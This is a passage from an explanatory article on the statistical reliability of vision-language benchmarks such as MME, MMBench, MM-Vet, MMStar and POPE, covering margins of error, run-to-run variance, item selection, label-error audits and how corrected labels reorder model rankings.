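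MME's equal weighting of large and small subtasks is a bigger source of error. The safest calculation treats each image as one unit, which contributes 200 points to its subtask's average if the model gets both answers right, 50 if it gets one right and 0 if it gets neither. For a model that gets both right on 80% of images, one on 15% and neither on 5%, the standard deviation is 66 points per image, so the standard error is 4.6 points for a subtask with 200 images and 14.7 for one with 20. If all 14 subtasks follow this pattern, the model's total is 2,345 out of 2,800, with a 95% margin of about 79 points. More than half of the variance comes from the four 20-image subtasks. Two versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on many of the same images, so the margin on the gap between them is smaller.

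### Variation between runs and between judges

A model's score can also change from one run to the next, because models normally pick each word at random from a set of likely ones. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from the model's answers to them. Only the second part shrinks when the model answers each question several times.

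How much repeated answering helps depends on how much the model's answers to the same question vary. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Answering each question twice and averaging cuts the variance by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. On a test of 198 questions, close to MM-Vet's size, ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points (12.9 to 6.8 with the slip corrected). A test of that size still could not reliably separate models with similar scores.

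Setting the temperature to 0 makes runs repeatable but does not make the score more accurate. Suppose a model that samples its answers would get half the questions right 60% of the time and the other half right 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it always gets the first half right and the second half wrong. Its answers no longer vary between runs, but its accuracy varies more between questions, and the total variance is the same as with one random answer per question.

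Few repeat runs have been published. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a vision-language benchmark, ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature 0, and the standard deviation stayed below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper warns against using this as an error bar, because every run used the same items and the choice of items is the main source of uncertainty. To compare models, it uses bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly drawing a new set of items from the original set, allowing the same item to appear more than once, and recording how much the score changes.

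*VMMU* (2025), which introduces a Vietnamese benchmark, reports results from running five commercial models five times each on 210 questions. The spread averaged ±3.5 points, and the order of the models stayed the same. OpenAI's o3 scored 79.6 ± 4.0. If the ±4.0 were a standard deviation, it would be larger than the 2.8 points that independent answers to 210 questions can produce, so it is probably a wider interval. Still, runs clearly differed by several points on a test of this size, and a single run could have given a misleading estimate of the 3.9-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

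The judge model also adds some variation to MM-Vet scores, but much less than the choice of questions does. The ± figure that Yu and colleagues print beside each total measures only the spread between GPT-4's repeated gradings, so it is not the full margin of error. Even a spread of 0.6, the largest in their main comparison, would raise a standard error of 3.39 points only to 3.44.

*MM-Vet v2* has 517 questions and reports the same kind of ± figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.8 ± 0.2 and GPT-4o scored 71.0 ± 0.2, and the paper describes Claude as "slightly outperforming" GPT-4o. The difference of 0.8 points equals about four questions. If the two models disagreed on 20% of the questions, the difference would have to reach 3.9 points to be statistically significant.

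The paper also reports both models' scores on the original 218 questions, all of which are in the new set. Claude led on these by 4.9 points, 74.2 to 69.3. If each model scored the same on the old questions in both evaluations, the totals imply that GPT-4o led by about 2 points on the 299 new ones. Some of that reversal probably reflects a real difference in ability, since the new questions include sequences of images, which GPT-4o handled better.

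Appropriate error bars are still uncommon. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them, reports that most of the literature treats a score as an exact measurement. *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (SR, 2025) makes the same criticism of work on vision-language models. Some published error bars are also too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%, so the true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

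Version 0.6 of LMMs-Eval, an open-source toolkit for testing multimodal models, added confidence intervals, clustered standard errors and paired tests, according to EvolvingLMMs-Lab's *Releases*. Researchers who use it no longer have to write the code for these statistics themselves.

### Are more questions always better?

Removing a question that both models get right, or both get wrong, changes their percentages but not the number of questions that each model alone gets right, so the evidence for one model over the other stays almost the same. Two models that differ on 8% of MMBench's 3,217 questions differ on about 257 questions, fewer than the 300 in the MMStar example, although MMBench is more than twice the size of MMStar.

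In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and removed those that models could answer without the image, those that nearly every model got right, and those they judged defective. The remaining 7,262 items, 31.2% of the pool, ranked 27 models almost as the full pool did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The pool doesn't include MME, MMBench, MM-Vet or MMStar, though it includes three of MMStar's source benchmarks.

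They also report that the smaller set separates models 78% better. That figure is the increase in the spread of scores relative to their average, and the average fell by 20 points, which alone would raise this ratio considerably. The standard deviation, calculated from their published scores, rose from about 9.6 points to 11.5, a real but much smaller improvement of 20%.

A correlation of 0.98 also allows changes in rank that would matter to a buyer or developer. After the filtering, GPT-5 fell from fifth place to eighth, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from eighteenth to twenty-second. The next three models had been only 0.4 points behind GPT-5, so a small change could have moved it down, but it now trailed the new fifth-placed model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by 4.3 points. GPT-5 had evidently done relatively well on the items that Yuan and colleagues removed, so the full and filtered sets do not measure quite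 the same thing.

### How much do questions and tasks overlap?

Removing questions at random can leave a benchmark's ranking of models nearly unchanged. In *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used results for more than 100 models on 18 benchmarks, including all four examined here. They ranked the models on a random share of each benchmark's questions, compared that ranking with the one from the full set, and averaged the agreement over 100 draws. On average, half of the questions or fewer were enough for a correlation of 0.95, and they call the rest redundant.

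"Redundant" here describes the effect on the ranking. The study did not check whether the questions resemble one another, and a benchmark whose questions were all completely different from each other could get the same result.

How many items are redundant also depends on the models being compared and on the purpose. Ranking the 50 best models required more items than ranking the 50 worst. For the best models, it required nearly 80% of the items in RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Predicting the models' scores rather than their ranking required over 90% of the items on average.

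The method somewhat overstates the agreement between the rankings. Each sample is part of the full set, so some of the same chance errors affect both rankings. Rankings from two halves with no questions in common would agree less, and their agreement would better indicate how the models would rank on new questions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to the tasks within MMBench, checking whether models that rank high on one ability also rank high on another. Among the top 50 models, recognising the emotion in an image and judging a social relationship gave similar rankings, while the ranking for recognising celebrities was largely independent of the others. Among the bottom 50, most pairs of abilities had correlations above 0.6. They suggest that weak models improve at everything together, whereas strong models have more distinct strengths and weaknesses.

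Small samples could produce part of the same pattern. Strong models have similar scores, and each ability may have little more than 125 questions. With margins of error of almost 6 points, chance would reorder the top 50 models differently for each ability, which would lower the correlations even if the abilities overlapped completely. The weak models' scores are further apart, so the same amount of noise changes their order less. High correlations in this study are therefore stronger evidence that abilities overlap than low correlations are that they are independent.

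### Why rank correlation is a weak test

Joshi, Yin, Adiga and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, argue against using rank correlation to judge whether a subset of benchmark items is good. Their 27 models range from about 1 to 10 billion parameters, and almost any selection of items will rank the large ones above the small ones. Random subsets of their data reached high rank correlations with nearly as few items as carefully chosen subsets.

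With 750 questions, half of MMStar has a margin of error of about 3.5 points at 60% accuracy. If models' scores range from 30% to 80%, errors of that size swap a few models with similar scores but leave the overall order intact, so the correlation stays high. If ten models all score within two points of each other, the same errors can put them in almost any order. A high correlation across a mixed pool is therefore little evidence that the benchmark can separate close models, which is what a developer choosing between two good models needs.

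For their own benchmark, DatBench, Joshi and colleagues select items by how well each one separates strong models from weak ones. The measure is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a right-or-wrong result on one item and a model's overall score:

*r* = ((*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*s*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

*M*₁ is the average overall score of the models that got the item right, *M*₀ the average of those that got it wrong, *s* the standard deviation of all the overall scores, and *q* the share of models that got it right. Imagine four models with overall scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70:

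| Models that get the item right | Point-biserial correlation |
|---|---|
| 60 and 70 | 0.89 |
| 40 and 70 | 0 |
| 40 and 50 | −0.89 |

If all four models answer an item correctly or all four get it wrong, the correlation is undefined and the item cannot distinguish between them. A negative correlation is a warning sign because it means weak models do better on the item than strong ones. Joshi and colleagues suspect that this is caused by cues in the text, sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, or test questions that leaked into training data.

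They define a benchmark's discriminative power as the sum of its items' correlations. Adding the items from highest correlation to lowest, they reach about 90% of that sum with the first 40% of items. The running total rises above 100% before falling back, because the items with negative correlations come last.

This shows how much the items differ in usefulness, but it doesn't show that the selected 40% would rank new models better than a random 40%. A random 40% has about 40% of the sum, so choosing the highest values first must give a larger share. With only 27 models, each item's correlation is also uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so some of the items were selected by chance. A stronger test would select the items with one group of models and measure their discriminative power with another.

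The selected items will also become less useful as models improve. An item that all 27 models fail cannot distinguish between them, but it may be needed to compare stronger ones. Joshi and colleagues therefore reserve up to 20% of DatBench for such items, after using a judge model to check that they are sound. They expect the most useful items to be different for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

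## How many of the labels are wrong?

Roughly 5 to 11% of the items in MME, MMBench and MMStar are probably defective. This estimate comes from one study of all three benchmarks, in which people checked only items that were hard for models, so it may be too low. MM-Vet has no known audit.

### Four kinds of defect

A model can give a sensible answer and still lose the mark for any of four reasons. The examples, again invented, use the bus-stop photograph.

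| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | The umbrella is yellow, but the gold label says green |
| Ambiguous item | "What is the person under the umbrella holding?" offers both "phone" and "handbag", and the person has one in each hand |
| Unreadable image | The question asks when the next bus leaves, but the stored photograph is too small for anyone to read the timetable |
| Scorer error | The gold label is "8:55" and the scoring program rejects "five to nine" |

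An item can have several of these defects. In AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams and one of MMStar's sources, a judge model flagged 131 items as defective. It marked 111 of them as ambiguous and 72 as mislabeled, so at least 52 got both marks.

Scorer errors can have trivial causes. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Yuan and colleagues identify synonyms, rounding and equivalent formulas as other causes.

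A scorer error lowers the scores only of models that phrase their answers in a certain way, whereas a wrong label lowers the score of every model that reads the image correctly. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) describe a large case of scorer error on MMStar in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*. A program that looks for option letters could not extract an answer from 10.3% of the replies from OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, which sometimes answered in prose, but it could from every reply by two open models.

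### What did people find among the hard items?

In *Information Density Principle for MLLM Benchmarks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 19 benchmarks, including MME, MMStar and both versions of MMBench. They randomly sampled up to 1,000 items from each and tested GPT-4o and two open models, InternVL-2.5 and QwenVL-2.5, on them. Each model named its best option and an alternative. The researchers counted an item as hard if the models' combined answer was wrong, or if all three models named the same two options.

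Five PhD candidates then independently checked the gold labels of the hard items. The panel kept a label if at least three members accepted it. It also kept a label if two members accepted it and two others saw no correct option, on the assumption that the latter two lacked specialist knowledge. In most other cases, the panel marked the item as defective because a different option was right, no option was right, or another option was as good as the labelled one.

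The paper reports a "fallacy" rate for each benchmark, which is the share of *hard* items that the panel found defective. It is easy to mistake this for the share of all items. Multiplying it by the share of items that were hard gives a figure for the whole sample:

| Benchmark | Hard items (% of sample) | Defective (% of hard items) | Defective (% of sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 20.6 | 52.6 | 10.8 |
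| SEED-Bench | 32.0 | 33.3 | 10.7 |
| MMBench 1.0 | 15.7 | 57.8 | 9.1 |
| MMStar | 54.6 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| MMBench 1.1 | 17.2 | 30.6 | 5.3 |

MMStar's fallacy rate is less than a quarter of the original MMBench's, but when the rates are converted to shares of the whole sample, the two differ by less than two points. That difference could be chance, since each figure in the last column has a margin of error of between 1.4 and 1.9 points. The improvement from MMBench 1.0 to 1.1 is too large for chance to explain easily.

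Fallacy rates vary so much because they depend on the models as well as on the labels. If a benchmark has 1,000 items, 80 of them defective, and models fail all 80 along with 500 sound items, the fallacy rate is 14%. If better models fail the same 80 but only 70 sound items, the rate rises to 53%, even though the labels are the same. MMStar has a low rate mainly because the three models failed so many of its sound items.

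The type of defect also differs between the benchmarks. About 96 of the 108 defective items in MME had the wrong label, while about 59 of the 91 in MMBench 1.0 were ambiguous. This makes sense, because a question with four options leaves more room for a second acceptable answer than a yes-or-no question.

MME's figure is the least certain. About 60% of its images are film posters, celebrities, landmarks or artworks, and a panel member who doesn't recognise an actor can't check the label without looking the actor up. The method also seems to miss ambiguity in yes/no questions. The panel recorded no ambiguous items in POPE, a yes/no benchmark about which objects are in a picture, but *RePOPE* (2025), a full re-annotation, classes 13.8% of POPE's "yes" items as ambiguous.

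### How many wrong labels do models happen to match?

Like MMBench's own filter, a review of failed items misses any wrong label that a model happens to match. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) provides the data to estimate how many are missed. Its main test set was ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Two separate teams have relabeled the 50,000 validation images, so Guo could see which of the original labels were wrong. The main relabeling found errors in 11.1% of them.

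Guo then collected the images that a given set of classifiers all got wrong and counted the wrong labels among them. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, *f* the share of images that all the classifiers fail, and θ the share of wrong labels among those failures. Checking the failures would then catch a share θ*f*/π of all the wrong labels. The last column below gives this share for Guo's results.

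| Items checked | Share of all items (%) | Defective among them (%) | Share of all defective items caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one classifier fails | 25 | 28 | 63 |
| ImageNet, four classifiers fail | 10.8 | 41 | 40 |
| ImageNet, 66 classifiers fail | 3.8 | 61 | 21 |
| VQA v2, six vision-language models fail | 13.4 | 66 | 46 |

The last row comes from VQA v2, a set of free-text questions about photographs with ten human answers each. Guo had no relabeled version of it, so the official answer was counted as disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it. This was true of 19% of the questions. Disagreement does not prove an error, but this row is the closest of the four to the benchmarks discussed here.

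If reviewers check only the images where every model disagrees with the label, adding models leaves them fewer images to check and raises the share that are mislabeled, but it also causes them to miss more of the wrong labels. With 66 classifiers, six in ten of the labels on these images are wrong, so the images are worth reviewing. But this method misses four in five of the mislabeled images, because at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label.

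Many wrong labels can go unnoticed when reviewers see only those that all 27 models disagree with. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of matching a particular wrong label, independently of the others. The probability that all 27 disagree with it is 0.95²⁷, or 25%, so three quarters of such labels would never reach a reviewer. Real models' answers overlap, so fewer would be missed in practice.

Guo's results also bear on the concern that MMStar may have more wrong labels because its team deliberately included items that most models failed. Selecting for difficulty can concentrate errors. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that one model misclassified under hundreds of different crops, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a model misclassified, but people then picked out clear photographs of single objects. One annotator checked a sample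 of ImageNet-A and found wrong labels for about 10% of the images, no more than in ImageNet itself.

MMStar's procedure was closer to ImageNet-A's, since three experts chose the final items by hand. Its estimated defect rate of 7.4% is no higher than the rates for SEED-Bench and the original MMBench, two of its sources. The experts probably discarded many faulty items as they read.

### Can a model do the checking?

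Human review is slow and expensive, so some teams use a judge model to decide whether a suspicious item is defective. When Joshi and colleagues built DatBench, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every item that all 27 of their models had failed, along with its image and gold label. They removed an item if GPT-5.2 flagged the label as wrong, the question as ambiguous or the image resolution as too low.

| Dataset | Items | Failed by all 27 models | Removed by the judge | Removed (% of all items) |
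|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 4,329 | 152 | 107 | 2.5 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 3,088 | 342 | 131 | 4.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 1,000 | 59 | 48 | 4.8 |
| ChartQAPro (complex charts) | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2 |
| MMMU-Pro (university exam questions) | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3 |

These percentages depend as much on the difficulty of the datasets as on the quality of their labels. The judge reviews an item only if no model's answer matches its label. It therefore reviewed only 4% of MMBench, but half of MMMU-Pro, because small models failed so often on that dataset. It rejected 70% of the items it reviewed in MMBench and 49% of those in MMMU-Pro.

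Joshi and colleagues removed 0.7% of the 214,354 questions in VQA v2, while Guo classes 19% of the official answers in the same set as disputed. Many of those disputes are harmless, because VQA v2's scoring rule accepts any answer given by at least three of the ten people who answered the question. Still, the 0.7% removal rate doesn't measure how many answers are open to question.

The 4,329 MMBench items exceed the number of questions in either version of the benchmark, so the count probably includes the rotated copies used for circular evaluation. If so, the 107 removals could affect from about 2 to 9% of the distinct questions with public answers, depending on whether the judge removed all the copies of a few questions or single copies of many.

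#### A strict judge removes good questions

The removal rates are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the judge's instructions favour removal. Joshi and colleagues told the judge, GPT-5.2, that none of the current state-of-the-art models could answer the question, although the models in their pool had only about 1 to 10 billion parameters. They also told it to mark a label as invalid when in doubt, on the grounds that discarding a valid hard item is better than keeping a bad one. This policy was reasonable for them because they had far more items than they needed.

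A human check of similar items gives a lower figure. Yuan and colleagues asked 12 models each question eight times and found 695 items, out of 23,250, that no model ever answered correctly. They checked these by hand and judged 27.8% to be defective and the rest to be valid but hard.

On seven of the same source datasets, the judge used by Joshi and colleagues marked 845 of 1,818 items (46%) as defective. One would expect a lower share, because weaker models fail more sound items, so defects should make up less of their failures. The strict instructions are a likely reason for the difference. Another possible reason is that the 695 items include questions from ZeroBench, a set of sound but extremely difficult questions designed to defeat every model.

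Experts would find some of the rejected items straightforward. In specialised subjects, a judge model can mark a correct label as wrong because it does not follow the reasoning behind it, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. This risk is a particular concern for MMMU-Pro, which consists of university exam questions.

#### A cautious judge misses bad ones

Guo measured the accuracy of a more careful method, in which two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined ImageNet photographs and a label counted as wrong only if both rejected it. Among images on which classifiers had failed, 86% of the rejected labels were wrong (the precision), and the judges caught 68% of the wrong labels (the recall). Among random images, precision fell to 68% and recall to 47%.

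Given both numbers, one can correct a judge's count:

true share of wrong labels = share rejected × precision / recall

On the random images, the judges rejected 7.5% of the labels. Multiplying by their precision (0.68) and dividing by their recall (0.47) gives 10.9%, close to the 11.0% that people had found. This correction works only if precision and recall were measured on the same kind of image as the labels being corrected. On ImageNet-A, the judges found one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found, so a correction using the figures above would be far off.

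#### Judges first, then people

Yuan and colleagues combined the two approaches for their full review. Their earlier filters had left 8,831 items, and they flagged an item if it met any of five conditions:

- all 12 models failed it;
- most answers agreed on something other than the gold label;
- the two most popular answers were nearly tied;
- the answers were widely scattered;
- the scoring program could not read at least half of the replies.

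These conditions are so broad that 5,477 of the 8,831 items (62%) met them. Five judge models from different companies voted on each of these items, then voted again after being shown the others' votes. People reviewed every item that at least three judges marked as defective and confirmed 1,569, which is 17.8% of the 8,831 items and 6.7% of the original pool.

About 193 of the 695 unanimous failures were defective, so they can account for at most an eighth of the 1,569 confirmed defects. All the others were in items that some model had answered "correctly" at least once, which matches the pattern in Guo's data. A review of unanimous failures alone would therefore have missed most of the defects that Yuan and colleagues found.

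Their total could be too low, because nobody checked the labels of items that the earlier filters removed, and people never saw the flagged items that the judges passed. It could also be too high, because reviewers who know that several models have already judged an item faulty may agree too readily. Yuan and colleagues warn that a different panel could reach different conclusions on some items. Their results do not apply directly to MME, MMBench, MM-Vet or MMStar, which their pool leaves out.

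### What if every model picks the same "wrong" answer?

An item is more suspect when the models that fail it agree on another answer. Degtiarev and colleagues searched MMStar for such cases using the saved answers of three small models (InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano). On 134 of the 1,500 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option, and it was not the gold label. All three models gave readable answers to 117 of these questions, and two models did for the other 17.

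| MMStar category | Items on which the models agreed against the label (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-grained perception | 14.4 |
| Coarse perception | 11.6 |
| Science and technology | 10.4 |
| Mathematics and the two reasoning categories | 4.4 to 6.8 |

The search takes little extra compute because it reuses answers from ordinary evaluation runs, but small software errors can hide most of the conflicts. An early version of the software copied gold labels into the models' recorded answers, which cut the number of unanimous conflicts it found from 134 to 12.

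The 134 items are only candidates for wrong labels, since nobody reviewed them. The models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence against a label than it would be if their errors were independent. Three models that each picked a wrong option at random on a four-option item would all choose the same one only one time in nine. But when two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64 to 74% of cases, compared with 26 to 27% by chance. Models probably learn similar habits from similar data, and small ones may overlook the same small details. Such shared errors could explain why the conflicts are most common in the perception categories, but so could careless labels.

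The 64 to 74% figure cannot settle the matter either, because wrong labels contribute to it. If two models correctly answer that an umbrella is yellow but the labeled answer is green, they are counted as sharing a mistake. Only people looking at the images can separate such cases from real shared errors.

Degtiarev and colleagues say that their 8.9% is of the same order as the error rate that Li, Li and colleagues reported for MMStar. The comparable MMStar figure is 7.4%, because the 8.9% is a share of all items and the published 13.5% is a share of hard ones. The 7.4% includes ambiguous questions and questions with no right option. Wrong labels alone affect about 4.3% of MMStar's items, or 65 questions.

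A study of ImageNet gives a rough idea of how many candidates might be real errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues showed annotators difficult cases in which GPT-4o disagreed with a carefully revised label. In about half of them, the annotators replaced the label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. If half of the 134 MMStar candidates were real errors, there would be 67, close to the estimate of 65. The match could easily be a coincidence, since ImageNet is a different task and the two MMStar studies did not compare their lists of items.

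*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), another study of ImageNet's labels, warns that defining label quality by what models agree on risks building their current biases into the benchmark. For example, if all of today's models misread a certain type of gauge, changing the labels to match their answers would hide that weakness.

### Why a random sample would be better

All these methods start with items that a model flags as suspicious, so they are useful for finding errors but poor for estimating an error rate. The approach predates vision-language models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag doubtful labels in ten test sets and showed each flagged example they checked to five online workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. The average error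 rate was at least 3.3%, and could be higher because they did not check the labels that the algorithm passed.

The same limit applies to lists of corrections. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected edition of a long-document benchmark, took its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. According to the paper, the overall error rate is still unmeasured. The paper also lists about 95 entries in which a capable system's answer differs from the answer key but the team could not prove the key wrong.

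A random sample avoids the problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a text-only exam benchmark, contain an error. Annotators checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, whether or not models had failed them. On MMStar, checking 300 random items would be enough to estimate the defect rate to within about 3 points, if the rate is near 7%.

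The share of wrong labels depends on what the checkers count as wrong. The two human relabelings of ImageNet give shares of 11.1% and 15.7%, and they disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the images. Much of the difficulty is that many photographs show several objects. One annotator may accept a label that names any of them, while another expects it to name the main one.

### MME and MM-Vet have had almost no checking

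There is no known full audit of MME's or MM-Vet's labels. The only human check of MME's labels is the panel's review of about 206 hard items, and no published review seems to cover MM-Vet. Li, Li and colleagues studied only multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks, and neither Joshi and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues included MM-Vet among their sources.

Looking for questions where models agree on an answer that differs from the label would be of little use on MME or MM-Vet. MME questions have only two possible answers, so models that are all wrong always agree, and their agreement adds no information. Degtiarev and colleagues tried their tools on another yes/no benchmark, HallusionBench, and concluded that the method was outside its working range there. MM-Vet has no option letters to compare, so someone would first have to decide which free-text answers mean the same thing.

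MM-Vet would be the easiest of the four to audit, because it has only 218 questions. At three minutes each, one person could check them all in about 11 hours. If its defect rate were similar to those of the other three benchmarks, between 11 and 24 questions would be faulty, and each could lower a model's score by up to 0.46 points.

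## Do wrong labels change which model comes out ahead?

Wrong labels usually lower every model's score without changing the ranking much. The ranking changes when the errors favor the way particular models tend to answer. On POPE, a popular yes/no benchmark, this effect was so strong that the ranking on corrected labels is almost unrelated to the original.

### How errors distort a score

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's labels are wrong and that a model gives the truly correct answer to a share *a* of the items. On items with correct labels, it earns the mark whenever it is right. On mislabeled items, a right answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer earns the mark only if it happens to match the wrong label. If the chance of such a match is *q*, the measured score is:

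(1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)*q*

If the gold label for a yellow umbrella is "green", for example, a model that mistakes it for green gets the mark. A four-option item has three wrong answers, one of which is the label, so *q* is about 1/3. On a yes/no item *q* is 1, because the only wrong answer is the label. With 9% of the labels wrong, the formula gives these scores:

| True accuracy (%) | Measured, four options (%) | Measured, yes/no (%) |
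|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 95 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| 90 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| 60 | 55.8 | 58.2 |

A perfect model scores only 91%, so the benchmark looks harder than it is. Gaps between models also shrink, because each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − *e*(1 + *q*) points to the measured score. With four options that is 0.88 points, so the 5-point gap between 95% and 90% is measured as 4.4 points. Detecting the smaller gap reliably would take roughly 20 to 30% more questions.

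The order stays the same as long as that factor is positive. The factor reaches zero only when 75% of the labels are wrong on a four-option test, or 50% on a yes/no test. At any plausible rate, neutral errors like these therefore can't reverse a ranking, except by making it easier for chance to reorder models with similar scores.

But the formula assumes that every model's mistakes are equally likely to match a wrong label. Without that assumption, let *m* be the share of mislabeled items on which a particular model gives the stored wrong answer. Its score is then (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*, where *a* is now the model's accuracy on the correctly labeled items. If 9% of the labels are wrong, a model that matches 40% of them gains 2.7 points on a model that matches 10%, which erases or reverses any smaller real lead the second model had.

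### POPE: errors that reward saying "yes"

POPE tests for object hallucination, which means reporting objects that are not in the picture. Every question has the form "Is there a [object] in the image?" The labels come from COCO, whose annotators marked every instance of 80 kinds of object in each photograph. POPE uses 500 of these photographs, with six questions about each. The label is "yes" for the three questions about objects the annotators marked and "no" for the three about objects they did not mark.

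The benchmark has three variants, which share the same "yes" questions but choose the absent objects differently. The random variant picks them at random, the popular variant uses the most common objects in the dataset, and the adversarial variant uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene.

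For *RePOPE*, two people looked at all 500 images again and agreed on a new label for each question: yes, no or ambiguous.

| Original label | Confirmed (%) | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| No | 94.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

The wrong "yes" labels mostly came from lookalikes, such as parsley that a COCO annotator had marked as broccoli, and the wrong "no" labels came from objects that annotators had overlooked, such as people in the background. Some cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The "no" labels were more accurate, with only 0.3% wrong in the random variant, which makes sense because an object picked from a list of 80 is seldom in the photograph.

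*RePOPE* corrects the wrong labels, drops the ambiguous questions and compares 17 open models on both sets of labels. POPE's main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of objects present that it reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Correct "no" answers do not appear in this formula. The figures below are averages over the three variants.

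| | InternVL2.5-26B | Ovis2-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers on POPE | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| F1 with original labels | 90.1% (1st) | 89.9% (3rd) |
| F1 with corrected labels | 91.3% (10th) | 94.2% (1st) |
| Objects missed, before and after | 98, then 12 | 206, then 56 |
| False reports, before and after | 217, then 215 | 86, then 84 |

When an image is wrongly labeled as containing broccoli, answering "no" counts as a miss and answering "yes" counts as correct. Ovis2-4B answered "no" more often than InternVL2.5-26B, so the new labels removed more of its misses (150, compared with 86).

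The averages for false reports combine two opposite changes. Correcting a "yes" label to "no" creates false reports, while correcting or dropping a wrong "no" label removes some. In POPE's random variant, where nearly all the "no" labels were sound, only the first change matters. InternVL2.5-26B's false reports rose from 60 to 111, and most of the other models' roughly doubled too, so the original labels had missed about half of the hallucinations this variant was supposed to count.

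The same pattern runs through all 17 models:

| "Yes" answers on POPE | Models | Change in rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 5 | All fell, by 6 to 10 places |
| 45 to 50% | 6 | From 5 places down to 3 places up |
| Under 45% | 6 | All rose, by 3 to 10 places |

The rank correlation between the two F1 orders, calculated from the published tables, is about 0.00. InternVL2.5-26B also fell from third place to joint thirteenth on plain accuracy, so the use of F1 does not explain the reordering. Models could easily move many places because the original scores were close, with the top 11 models within 1.3 points of each other.

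The corrected ranking depends partly on the relabelers' judgement. They removed more "yes" questions as ambiguous than they corrected. Someone who counts a teddy bear as a bear would have kept some of the removed questions and marked "no" answers to them as wrong. The published totals do not separate the effect of corrections from the effect of removals.

A later study, *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), shows how these errors can mislead researchers who examine a model's mistakes. In its system, a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, settles some questions alone and passes the others to a larger model. Among the POPE questions that the small model settled from a single look at the image, 234 answers counted as wrong under POPE's labels. In 225 of them, the model said that an object labelled as present was absent. Under *RePOPE*'s labels, 137 of the 234 answers are correct and 41 are removed as ambiguous,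 which leaves 56 actual mistakes.

The four methods that Ding and Zhang compared on both sets of labels kept their order in all three variants. In the random variant, however, SpecLook's lead over DeepEyes-7B, a larger model that zooms in on images, grew from 1.0 point on the original labels to 3.7 on the corrected ones. Errors spread evenly at POPE's rate would have reduced a 3.7-point lead only to about 3.3, so the original labels must have favoured DeepEyes-7B's answers.

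### ImageNet: models that learned the mistakes

A model can also match wrong labels because it trained on data with the same mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compares 13 models on the old and new labels of 31,250 ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. Five are vision-language models. The others include classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels, such as EVA-02, and models trained to match images with captions, such as SigLIP 2.

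The last column below shows how often each model repeated the old label on the 2,972 photographs where the relabelers found ImageNet objects but not the one the old label named. It is calculated from the study's figures.

| Model | Old labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) | Repeated a rejected label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 | 61 |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 | 48 |
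| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7 | 76.7 | +7.9 | 30 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 | 14 |

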